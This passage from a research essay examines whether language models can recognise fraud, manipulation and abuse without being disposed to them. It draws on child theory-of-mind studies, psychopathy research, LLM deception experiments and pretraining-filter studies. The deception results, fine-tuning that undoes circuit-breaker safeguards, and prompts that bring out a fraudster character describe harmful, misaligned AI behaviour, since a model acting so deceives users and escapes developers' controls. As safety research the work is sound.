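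The method works only if the ordinary writer occasionally produces the sort of line a fraudster would. Classifiers also make mistakes, so some of the highest-scoring lines will be odd rather than convincing. Even so, a fluent writer who is good at recognizing fraud has most of what it takes to write a fraudster's lines. When one assistant can both write fluently and recognize fraud, keeping those abilities apart depends largely on what it is disposed to do.

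In the sum over characters, the model's ability to write as a fraudster, $P(y \mid x, c)$, and its tendency to do so, the weight $P(c \mid x)$, are separate factors. In principle, training could reduce the weight to almost zero without changing the ability, and the model would then resemble the fraud investigator.

The two factors are connected, however, because the weight depends on the model's knowledge of how each character writes. Better knowledge makes the weight move faster. With a ratio of 30, three suspicious lines raised the chance of a fraudulent continuation from 2% to 99.8%. If the model knew fraudsters less well and its ratio was only 3, the same lines would raise the chance to about 36%. So a model that is better at spotting a fraud also continues it more readily, whereas an investigator who recognises a fraud becomes warier.

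They differ because a pure predictor treats suspicious lines as evidence about the person whose text it is continuing, while the investigator treats them as evidence about somebody else. A model can do what she does if it keeps track of who wrote what. When a user pastes the inheritance letter into a conversation and asks whether it is genuine, the fraudster wrote the letter and the Assistant will write the answer. The model's knowledge of fraud then helps it predict that a sensible assistant would warn the user. Post-training has to make the model keep the two writers separate even when a user tries to blur the distinction.

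### Actors and novelists

The usual reply to the objection about imitators is that people often imitate vice without being harmed by it. An actor can play a poisoner every night for a year without becoming more likely to poison anyone. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as a role-player, which invites comparison with an actor. The actor's case does show that someone can portray a vice convincingly without being disposed to it. Plato was probably too strict about this, although he let the good man play an unworthy character in jest, or briefly while that character is doing something good.

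The comparison with an actor is weaker because an actor has a life outside the part. If the theatre catches fire during the murder scene, he drops the knife and helps people to the exit. If Shanahan and colleagues are right that a model does nothing but role-play, it has no such person behind its characters. On Marks and colleagues' account, it has something closer to one, the Assistant, which can write a murderer for a user's novel much as a novelist does. The reply then depends on how firmly the Assistant stays in charge. Owain Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts until it gave its name as Hitler, which suggests that modest further training can put another character in the Assistant's place.

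Plato's worry that imitation becomes habit also applies more directly to a model than to an actor. Playing a villain may or may not change an actor, but a developer who trains a model further on a villain's lines changes the numbers that produce its behaviour, in order to make such lines more likely.

The most serious weakness of the comparison with actors concerns vices that people commit with words. An actor who plays a murderer kills nobody, and neither does a novelist who writes about one. But a fraudulent letter that a model writes "in character" is a real fraudulent letter, and if someone sends it to a pensioner, she can lose real money. A bullying message or a manipulative reply to a lonely user can also do real harm, even when it is written in character. The actor's example is therefore reassuring about murder but much less so about deceit, manipulation and verbal cruelty, which are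 the vices a text predictor is best placed to commit.

The remaining difference between portraying a lie and telling one is who receives the words and what they take them to be. An investigator who writes a sample fraud letter for a training course knows that her readers are bank clerks who know it is a sample. A model that gets the same request from a bank and from a swindler may write the same letter for both, and often it can tell them apart only by what the user says the letter is for.

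## Mental abilities that serve both kindness and manipulation

A swindler who writes to a pensioner has to work out what she will believe, and so does a bank clerk who writes to warn her. Both use *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to other people and so predict what they will do. If kindness and manipulation both depend on this ability, a developer can't remove it from a model to prevent manipulation without also damaging the model's capacity for kindness.

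*Non-linearities in Theory-of-Mind Development* gives a standard example of a false-belief test. Sam thinks his soccer ball is in the garage, but it is in the garden. When asked where Sam will look, typical five-year-olds who know where the ball is will say the garage. Typical three-year-olds will say the garden, because they can't yet separate what Sam believes from what they know. A harder, *second-order* version asks what one person thinks that another person believes.

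### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Theory of mind covers feelings as well as beliefs, but a person can understand a feeling without sharing it. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone feels, from emotional empathy, which is coming to feel something similar. A nurse who sees that a patient is frightened has cognitive empathy, and if his fear makes her own stomach tighten, she has emotional empathy as well. A torturer also needs cognitive empathy, but emotional empathy would probably get in the way.

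A simple formula shows how one ability could serve opposite ends. Write $s$ for something a speaker could say, $b$ for a belief the listener might form on hearing it, and $V(b)$ for how much the speaker wants the listener to hold that belief. A speaker who plans ahead chooses the statement with the highest value of

$$\sum_{b} P(b \mid s)\,V(b)$$

Theory of mind supplies $P(b \mid s)$, the speaker's prediction of what the listener will believe, and the speaker's aims supply $V$. A salesman and a customer's friend may have the same $P$, both predicting that the words "only two left" will convince the customer that she must decide today. But their $V$ differs. The salesman says the words because he wants her to believe that, while her friend doesn't want her to and tells her to sleep on it.

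If people work roughly like this, damage to $P$ would make them worse manipulators and worse friends. But the formula treats $P$ as a single ability, and the experiments on children give some reason to doubt that.

### Children who learn to lie

Talwar and Lee (2008), in *Social and Cognitive Correlates of Children's Lying Behavior*, told children aged three to eight not to peek at a toy and then left them alone with it. According to *Children who start lying around three or four*, a summary on the parenting website Artful Parent, 82% of the 150 children peeked, and 64% of those who peeked denied it. Children who denied peeking tended to score better on false-belief tests. Many of the young liars gave themselves away, for instance by naming the toy they said they hadn't seen. Children rarely lie well enough to fool an adult until they are seven or eight, and Talwar and Lee link that later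 skill to second-order understanding.

The link between lying and theory of mind is weak but consistent. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of .23. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 children in the better half on theory of mind would also be in the half that lies more, against 43 of every 100 in the other half. So most of the variation in lying among children comes from other factors.

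Unlike correlations, a training experiment can show which comes first. Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, used a game in which a child hid a candy under one of two cups and could win it only by misleading the researcher about which one. They chose 42 three-year-olds who had told the truth in all ten rounds and randomly assigned them to six sessions on either other people's beliefs or reasoning about quantities. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes one exercise from the training on beliefs, in which children discovered that a pencil box did not contain pencils and then said what somebody else would expect to find in it. The children in this group worked out for themselves how to use these lessons in the game. They lied more afterwards than the comparison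 group did, and the difference lasted for a month.

Evidence from following children over time is less clear-cut. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, tested 104 children three times at four-month intervals. Better false-belief scores predicted more lying at the next test, but earlier lying did not predict better scores. They interpreted this as a one-way causal link from false-belief understanding to lying. But the simple correlations were .23 and .27 from understanding to later lying, and .11 and .18 from lying to later understanding, a modest difference in a sample this size.

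Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, followed 97 children in much the same way. They found that false-belief understanding did not predict lying, but two simpler abilities did, namely knowing that people can want different things and knowing that people learn things by seeing them. This suggests that $P$ has several parts, and that lying may need only some of them. That would be little help to a developer trying to remove lying without harming kindness, because a child who doesn't understand that people want different things will also be bad at choosing presents.

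The same kind of training can also lead children to tell kind lies. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave children aged nine and ten a disappointing gift, such as a garbage bag, from an adult who said she had picked it herself. They kept the 66 children who told her the truth about it and later finished the study, and randomly split them into two groups for four weekly lessons. One group discussed what story characters thought and intended, and the other discussed physical events. The scores below run from 0 to 8 for understanding and from 0 to 2 for kind lies, with the second point for backing up the lie with a plausible explanation.

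| Average score | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, trained group | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Understanding, comparison group | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Kind lies, trained group | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Kind lies, comparison group | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

In the trained group, kind lies rose and fell along with understanding, as we would expect if one caused the other. However, each group had a single teacher, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the teachers. The lessons also contained lies. In one story, a girl who wants a turn on a swing falsely tells her friend that his mother needs him at home. Gao and colleagues had left out a story about a white lie to avoid coaching the children, but the children still read about a selfish one. It is hard to say how much they learned from that example and how much from discussing what the characters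 believed.

Gao and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Thiede and colleagues that raised children's empathy, in the sense of shared feeling, and found no increase in kind lies. So understanding others seems to matter more than sharing their feelings, even for lies told out of consideration. Gao and colleagues cite *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016), which pooled 76 studies of 6,432 children, as showing that children with a better theory of mind behave more helpfully.

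### Whether bullies understand more than other children

If manipulating people requires understanding them, bullies might understand people better than other children do. In *Social cognition and bullying: Social inadequacy or skilled manipulation?*, Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999) set out to challenge the stereotype of the "oafish" bully. Later writers cite them for the view that bullies understand their victims' pain and use that understanding to gain status.

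Findings since then are mixed. In a thesis on bullying among young children, Monks (2000) found that young bullies did not have the superior theory of mind reported in older ones. They were physically strong, and other children tended to reject them. According to *Theory of Mind and physical bullying in preschool children*, some studies find that bullies have better theory of mind and others that they have worse, and among preschool children better theory of mind has been associated with less aggression. Part of the conflict may come from grouping different kinds of bullies together. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* presents the hypothesis that poor theory of mind is found in children who both bully and are bullied, who tend to lash out in anger, rather than in those who bully to get their way.

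In *Meta-Representational Skills in Bullying Roles*, Belacchi and Benelli (2020) found that, among 117 primary-school children, those who took hostile roles reported less empathy. But empathy explained only about 6% of the differences between children, beyond the 16% explained by the ability to define words. These results are consistent with children in hostile roles caring a little less than others but being no cleverer.

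These studies don't show that bullying works without theory of mind. They compare bullies with other children, and a bully who understands people only as well as other children do can still use that understanding to hurt someone. Turning a child's friends against her takes considerable insight into people, unlike knocking her over, and is closer to what a text predictor could do.

### Knowing right from wrong without caring

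In terms of the formula, a person could have an accurate $P$ and a $V$ that gives no weight to anybody else. Psychopaths are the example usually proposed. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, tested 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, along with 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 moral dilemmas and answered yes or no to whether he would do the thing described. Seven dilemmas involved indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that diverts a trolley and kills one person to save five. The other fourteen involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

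All three groups said yes less often to direct harm, and the psychopaths' answers did not differ significantly from the other groups'. During a stressful test, stress hormones rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths, which suggests that the psychopaths' emotional responses were flatter. Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care about the difference.

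The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In four of the dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups. There were only 14 psychopaths, so that is a difference of three to six people, and a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. The question was also "Would you?", and a person can say he would do something he thinks is wrong.

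Later studies have separated moral judgment from moral choice. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reaches the conclusion in its title, and *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports the same pattern from other work. If that is right, Cima's team should have found a difference in what psychopaths say they would do, and perhaps would have found one if they had studied more men. According to Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), studies that ask psychopaths directly about right and wrong have not found consistent deficits. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* calls the evidence mixed, but says that psychopaths very often classify words such as "theft" and "charity" as other people do.

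Psychopaths might lie to researchers. Cima and colleagues tried to rule this out with a questionnaire about things like how important it is to keep a promise to a friend, and again found no significant differences. Such a questionnaire seems even easier to fake than a dilemma, but a psychopath would have to know other people's moral views to pretend to share them.

In subtler cases, the knowledge does seem incomplete. Healthy adults distinguish moral offences, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, and some studies have found that psychopaths do this badly. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, who told participants that exactly half the items belonged in each category. Psychopathy as a whole did not predict worse sorting, although its emotional component did, and intelligence accounted for 54% of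 the variation in answers. The paper suggests that intelligent people can do such a task by picking up patterns in how others use language. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles. It found that psychopathic traits did affect judgments when the questions separated frightening someone from injuring them.

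The evidence supports the limited conclusion that some people can tell right from wrong in plain cases and still do wrong. A psychopath can understand decency without practising it, just as a fraud investigator can understand fraud without committing it. Developers therefore have reason to doubt that giving a model a thorough understanding of ethics will make it behave ethically. The evidence also weakens the case for deleting a model's knowledge of vice, because psychopaths lack concern for other people, and deleting knowledge would not supply it.

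### False beliefs and deception in language models

Deceiving someone on purpose means planning for them to hold a false belief, so psychologists have long treated deception as evidence of theory of mind. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models. It reports that Hagendorff (2024) found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could carry out deceptive strategies, while a version of OpenAI's older GPT-3 failed even in simple scenarios. In a 2023 study by O'Gara, language models played a game in which one player is secretly a killer, and GPT-4 avoided being caught as the killer more often than smaller models did. All of these models are now several generations old.

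These results don't show that the ability to deceive grew out of the ability to track beliefs. According to the review, it is still unclear whether the jump came from larger models, from memorising more text, or from newer training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Memorisation is a serious possibility because the classic tests appear in many psychology papers, which may be in a model's training data. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) cites one paper reporting that models match adults on higher-order theory-of-mind tasks and another reporting that trivial changes to the tasks make models fail. For example, if the pencil box were made of clear plastic, a person passing by would see what is in it, so a model that still says the person would expect pencils has probably learned the story and not the reasoning.

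Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared a series of open-weight models and found that reading comprehension had improved from model to model, but theory of mind had not improved as much. This is weak evidence against the idea that better text prediction automatically brings better insight into people. Aoshima and Akiyama treat theory of mind as a safety matter because a model that tracks what its overseers believe is better able to mislead them. *AVCORP* (2026) instead applies theory of mind to identifying and resisting deception, as one would expect if the same ability can help with both deceiving and resisting deception.

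Tests like Hagendorff's look only at what a model writes, and two quite different mechanisms could write the same thing. A stronger test would start inside the model. Researchers would look for the activations that encode what another person believes, perhaps with a linear probe, then weaken them and measure three things:

- how well the model misleads an opponent in a game such as O'Gara's;
- how well it comforts, teaches or warns someone, or handles the sort of white lie that *TactfulToM* (2025) is about;
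- how well it does something unrelated, such as arithmetic.

If the model got worse at both deceiving and comforting but not at arithmetic, deception and kindness would share a mechanism. If it got worse at deceiving but not at comforting, they would be at least partly separate. Researchers would also need to run the reverse test, weakening whatever makes the model deceive and then checking whether it can still follow the story of Sam and his soccer ball. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) offers a causal framework for getting from what models write to what produces it. Results about outputs alone don't settle whether deception and kindness share a mechanism.

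### How far the human findings carry over

The three-year-olds in the study by Ding and colleagues already wanted the candy, so once they understood that the researcher could be wrong about the cups, they had a reason to lie. A base model has no such lasting desire, because the prompt supplies its aim. Better theory of mind would make every character it can play more capable, including both the comforting nurse and the swindler, but it would not make the swindler more likely to appear in answer to an ordinary question.

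The order of learning also differs. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, understanding came before lying, whereas pretraining exposes a model to false beliefs, lies, apologies and condolence letters mixed together. The model might learn one general skill or many separate habits.

A model learns about right and wrong largely from how other people use words, and *Psychopaths and blame* suggests that some psychopaths do too. As with psychopaths, a model's good answers to moral questions are poor evidence of good conduct. The comparison is limited, because a psychopath's indifference is a lasting trait, whereas the same model can write as someone who cares or as someone who doesn't. Models have no stress hormones to measure, so researchers have to watch what a model does to find out which of the two they are dealing with.

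Researchers can weaken an ability in one copy of a language model and compare it with an unaltered copy. They could not ethically weaken a child's understanding to see whether she became less kind. The training studies on children instead added an ability and then looked for its effects. Most taught understanding, but Wang and colleagues describe one from 2018 that taught children to deceive and found that they did better on false-belief tests the next day, though the gain may have come from repeated practice. The claim that removing the ability to manipulate would damage empathy is therefore an inference from experiments that only strengthened abilities.

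## Whether a model must read vicious text to recognise vice

Developers can pretrain one language model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without its abusive text, then compare how well the two recognise abuse. This comparison tests premises 2 and 3 together. If a model can recognise a vice only by learning to predict it from text, the model trained without abusive text should be worse at recognising abuse.

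A model trained without abusive text is usually worse at recognising abuse, though often not by much. But when researchers removed text about medicine instead, their models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as before.

### Filters for abusive language

The early filters were word lists. C4, a widely used 2019 corpus of English web pages, originally left out any page that contained even one word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Developers later turned to classifiers such as Perspective API, a Jigsaw service that scores how likely a text is to be toxic, from 0 to 1. Jigsaw trained it on forum comments that people had labelled for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity groups.

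Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how such filters affect a model. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on different versions of C4 and of the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, web pages and scientific papers. For some versions they removed every document that scored above a threshold. For an "inverse" version they removed the cleanest documents, which raised the share of toxic text.

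To measure toxic output, the researchers had each model continue prompts 25 times each and counted how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of hate speech and offensive stereotypes, then tested it on new ones. The table shows the percentage change in each measure relative to a model trained on all of C4.

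| Removed from C4 | Share kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

A model's toxic output and its ability to recognise toxicity rise and fall together, as premises 2 and 3 predict. Longpre and colleagues call this a trade-off, and advise developers who want a model to identify toxicity to use an inverse filter and reduce toxic output later by other means. *Safety Pretraining* and the experiments with 4chan text, described earlier, also showed some benefit from training a model on unpleasant material.

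But filtering at a threshold of 0.5 reduced toxic output by about a third and recognition of toxic text by less than 2%. Only the strictest filter reduced recognition much, and mainly on some of the tests. The largest drop, from 84.2 to 75.6, came on one round of DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be difficult. The score is the percentage of the time that a model rates a randomly chosen hateful example above a randomly chosen harmless one, so the filtered model got about 24 such comparisons in 100 wrong instead of 16. On Toxigen, which collects subtle slights such as stereotyping, the score fell by less than a point. The filter may have removed insults and threats but left plenty of polite contempt for the model to learn from.

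So the strong version of premise 3, on which vicious text is the only source, gets little support here. The weak version gets more. Even the most heavily filtered model recognised abuse well above chance, but every model trained on labelled abuse for 10,000 steps before the test. The test therefore measured how well a model can learn to recognise abuse from labelled examples. A threshold of 0.3 also leaves a good deal of mildly unpleasant text in the corpus, so every model had trained on some.

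The strictest filter also did not make abuse hard to bring out. For 55% of toxic prompts, the most heavily filtered model still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25, compared with 85% for the unfiltered model. We would expect this from Wolf and colleagues' theorem that a suitable prompt can bring out any behaviour whose weight is above zero.

### What else the toxic documents contained

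The fall in question-answering performance is harder to explain, since the questions had nothing to do with abuse. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have had less text to learn from. But another of their filters, which removed text unlike Wikipedia and books, discarded 54% of C4 at its strictest, and question answering still improved slightly. The loss of text is therefore probably not the full explanation, and the toxic documents probably contained something useful.

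In the Pile, books scored higher than any other source on profanity, toxicity and sexual content, and they also scored high on quality, perhaps because published novels are well edited and contain a lot of bad behaviour. Removing the books, about 7% of the data, reduced toxic output by 6.2%, recognition of toxicity by 1.3% and question-answering performance by 2.7%. Removing the academic papers, about 13% of the data, barely changed any of the three. A filter for unpleasant language will therefore remove some of the best-written text in a corpus, including much of its writing about why people are cruel to each other.

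However, a model's toxic output can rise while its ability to recognise toxicity falls. When Longpre and colleagues removed Wikipedia, which makes up only 2% of the Pile, toxic output rose by 4.2% and recognition fell slightly. When they removed the highest-quality documents from C4, toxic output rose by 9.7% and recognition fell by 0.9%. Toxic output probably depends on how much abuse a model expects to find in a text, as well as on how well it knows what abuse looks like. A model could hardly get better at predicting abuse and worse at recognising it if these were a single ability. In the sum over characters, the first factor is the weight of a character and the second is the model's picture of how that character writes.

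### Whose text the filters remove

Two years earlier, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) tested much stricter filters on models of 1.4 billion parameters trained on C4. The lowest toxicity threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. Without any prompt, the chance that at least one of 25 texts was toxic fell from 16% to 4%. A toxicity classifier that used the model's internal activations got only modestly worse (its F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.73). The filtering therefore left most of the ability to detect toxicity intact, at least when the classifier had labelled examples to learn from.

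The filtered model did become worse at predicting abusive text. With filtering, the average probability that the model assigned to the actual next token fell from about 10% to 8.5% on the cleanest documents and from about 7.3% to 3% on the most toxic ones. These are geometric averages, converted from the prediction errors in the paper.

The filtered model also became worse at predicting text about some groups of people. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but the filtered model did worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, filtering most hurt the prediction of text about Hispanic Americans, which had been the easiest to predict. It also hurt the prediction of tweets in African-American English more than tweets in the English typical of white Americans. Welbl and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues, working at the same time,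 also found that detoxifying a model harms its handling of African-American English more.

The problem comes largely from the classifiers. They tend to give higher toxicity scores to African-American English and to text containing identity terms such as "gay", partly because these terms often appear in abusive comments. A filter built on these scores removes gay people's ordinary writing about their own lives along with insults aimed at them. The same errors also affect measurements of the filtered model's toxicity. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30% contained the word "gay". Human raters found that most outputs with very high toxicity scores after strong interventions were not toxic.

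This is a case of losing some virtue by removing vice. An assistant that has read little by or about a group of people is poorly equipped to be considerate towards them. But the loss comes from sorting the text badly, not from premise 1, since nobody needs to read slurs to treat a gay man decently. Welbl and colleagues say the loss may be avoidable if researchers can build less biased classifiers. If virtue depended on vice, some loss would remain however good the classifier became.

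### Models that never learned medicine

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. In some runs they removed whole documents about medicine. In others they filtered individual tokens, so that a history of a town could keep everything except its sentence about a cholera outbreak. They filtered tokens in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also hides the tokens from the model.

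Removal worked very well. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering was less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, and the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

These models could nonetheless recognise medicine. Rathi and Radford fitted linear probes to tell medical tokens from others. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. They then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. On new health questions, the model with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. The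 model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

The model with the least medical knowledge was the best at refusing medical questions, which suggests that ignorance of a subject doesn't prevent a model from recognising it. This fits Rathi and Radford's view that a filtered model detects unfamiliar words, such as "catheter". Bullies mostly use ordinary words, though, so the result may not extend to bullying.

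They tested this idea by fitting new probes to distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease, both within the field they had removed. The filtered models did poorly compared with the unfiltered one. Apparently they could identify a text as medical but not much about what kind of medicine it covered. This doesn't matter for refusing medical questions, but a filtered model would be useless to a hospital that wanted an assistant to discuss migraines and decline questions about epidemics.

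The imaginary program that had read only honest letters had the same trouble with the frightened widow's letter. Welbl and colleagues' figures show that unfamiliarity would be a poor test for abuse. Their strictest filter made abusive web pages harder for the model to predict, and it gave the next token a probability of about 3%. But even a model trained on unfiltered data gave the next token in an ordinary tweet less than 1%, and in African-American English about 0.4%. A program that flagged unfamiliar text would therefore flag most tweets before it flagged the abusive web pages.

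### Subject and manner

Filtering out medical text removes a subject, while filtering out toxic text removes a manner of writing. A subject has its own vocabulary, so a classifier can find the text, and a model trained without it can tell from the unfamiliar words when someone raises the subject. Toxic text is harder to find because it uses ordinary words, and a model trained without examples of it lacks that cue.

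Deception looks like an extreme case of manner. People can usually recognise an insult from the comment alone, which is why Jigsaw could ask them to label comments, but they often can't recognise a lie that way. When a salesman says "Only two left", his honesty depends on what is in the stockroom and what he knows about it, and a classifier can't determine either from the text. Manipulation has the same difficulty, since a friend and a swindler can give the same advice in the same words. Cruelty is closer to toxicity, because much of it consists of insults and threats, but a cruel remark can also be polite. We should therefore expect filters to be less accurate for deception and manipulation than for toxicity, and models trained on the filtered text to get no more warning from unfamiliar words than models trained on text filtered for toxicity.

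Some kinds of deceit do have their own subject matter. Fake investment schemes have their jargon, and so do the methods researchers use to catch an AI system misbehaving. Rathi and Radford propose extending their work to what they call filtering for alignment. Their targets include vague traits of character, stories about AI systems that turn against people, and documents about how developers monitor and test models. They hypothesise that their results are likely to extend to these areas. Given their explanation of why filtering worked for medicine, this seems plausible for documents about testing but doubtful for traits of character.

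Filtering by subject also has a drawback even where it works. If a developer removed everything about advance-fee fraud, including the consumer advice, the model might still notice that the inheritance letter belonged to an unfamiliar subject. But it might not be able to tell that letter from a bank's warning about such letters, which belongs to the same subject. The filtered medical models were poor at distinctions of this kind. It is acceptable for an assistant to decline to discuss weapons, but the pensioner needs to know which of the two letters to believe.

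Loss masking might offer a way round this, though it remains untried for deceit. A developer could keep a court report about a fraud in the training data and mask only the swindler's quoted letter. The model would read the letter, because it helps to predict the judge's comments on it, but would not be trained to write one. This comes close to Plato's rule that the city's guardians should know vice without imitating it, so a next-word predictor can follow that rule at least in part. However, Rathi and Radford note that a model may form useful internal representations of masked text. A fraud-spotting assistant needs these, but they would also be a start towards writing such letters. In their experiments, masked models relearned medicine with less further training than models whose medical tokens had been hidden altogether.

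### Whether ignorance lasts

A developer who removes text usually wants the model's ignorance to survive later training. *Deep Ignorance* has the best evidence on this. The experiment filtered biology that could contribute to weapons out of the pretraining data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filter flagged documents using a list of about 6,000 terms, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents. Filtering removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored near chance on questions about the removed field and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

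The researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models improved but stayed noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. Existing safeguards added after pretraining were much weaker. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when harmful material comes up, soon stopped working. It failed even when the further training used only encyclopedia articles, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

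Rathi and Radford found a similar advantage for medicine. Restoring medical ability to the largest model trained with token removal took about 13 times as much medical text as restoring it to a model that had learned medicine before its developers tried to make it forget. They also found that filtering became more effective as models grew, whereas Jeff Wu had expected it to become less effective for racist text. His prediction may still hold for manner, and perhaps also for subjects in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable model might learn a field from the few examples that get past the filter, and their largest model was far smaller than commercial ones.

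*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a less successful filter, tested at Anthropic on knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. The researchers did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

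One of their side results ought to worry anyone who plans to filter for deception. They compared several classifiers on artificial documents that language models had written as examples of harmful and harmless text. A large language model with written instructions on what to flag did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's dangerous knowledge. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* uses much the same scoring method, and deception is harder to define than weapons chemistry.

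All these results concern what a model has learned in training. *Deep Ignorance* also tested models on 1,000 questions written from the summaries of biology papers, with and without the summary supplied. The filtered models were close to guessing without the summary, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the supplied text, but no combination of safeguards held up when the model was also trained further on the removed material. In general, filtering controls what a model knows by itself and does little about what it can do with information someone gives it.

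This is a serious limit for the vices, because a manner is easy to supply. Someone who wants help with a fraudulent letter can paste in three old ones, and in the earlier fraud example a few suspicious lines were enough to undo the filtering. The person may not even need examples. Nobody can deduce the details of a laboratory method from general good sense, but a model that understands a pensioner's hopes and fears can probably work out how to deceive her. The three-year-olds whom Ding and colleagues taught about false beliefs learned to mislead the researcher without being taught to lie, though most of them had no doubt heard a few lies at home. So filtering out a manner is likely to have a less lasting effect than filtering out a subject.

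The same limit helps with recognition. An assistant trained without text about fraud could be given a consumer guide to common scams whenever somebody asked about a suspicious letter. *Deep Ignorance* suggests a similar arrangement for sensitive biology, in which developers give trusted users a version of the model that can consult a restricted database. However, the questions in that experiment were easy because the summary contained the answers. Spotting a new scam with a guide to old ones takes more judgment, and a model trained without examples of scams might follow the guide too literally.

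### Filtering for deception itself

None of this settles what would happen if a developer filtered a corpus for deception, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The same is probably true of cruelty, apart from the abusive language that toxicity filters catch. Chen and colleagues suggest, as future work, removing AI research papers that describe strategies for deception, scheming and sabotage, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. They think this might make models less able and less inclined to deceive. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a paper on strategic lying by language models, describes the link between training data and deception as often overlooked. It notes that the Pile contains the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and that models may have learned deceptive patterns from them.

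Longpre and colleagues trained a model on the Pile without the Enron emails, which they removed along with film subtitles, chat logs and similar sources, about 1% of the dataset in total. The model's toxic output and its ability to recognise toxicity hardly changed. But they did not measure lying, and most of the Enron emails are innocent anyway. A toxicity filter would not have separated the honest emails from the dishonest ones, because it would have kept a polite email that misled an investor and removed an honest one full of swearing.

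The closest experiment to a deception filter is by Tice and colleagues, who removed discussion of AI systems from the corpus of a model that had also received extra text about well-behaved AI. Among other things, they measured the model's "Dark Triad" traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a disposition to manipulate people). Filtering reduced these traits only a little further, and its benefits on their main tests of misalignment shrank after post-training. They concluded that such small gains didn't justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful text. However, they filtered by subject, removing text about AI but leaving in text about human con artists, from which a model could learn to manipulate people.

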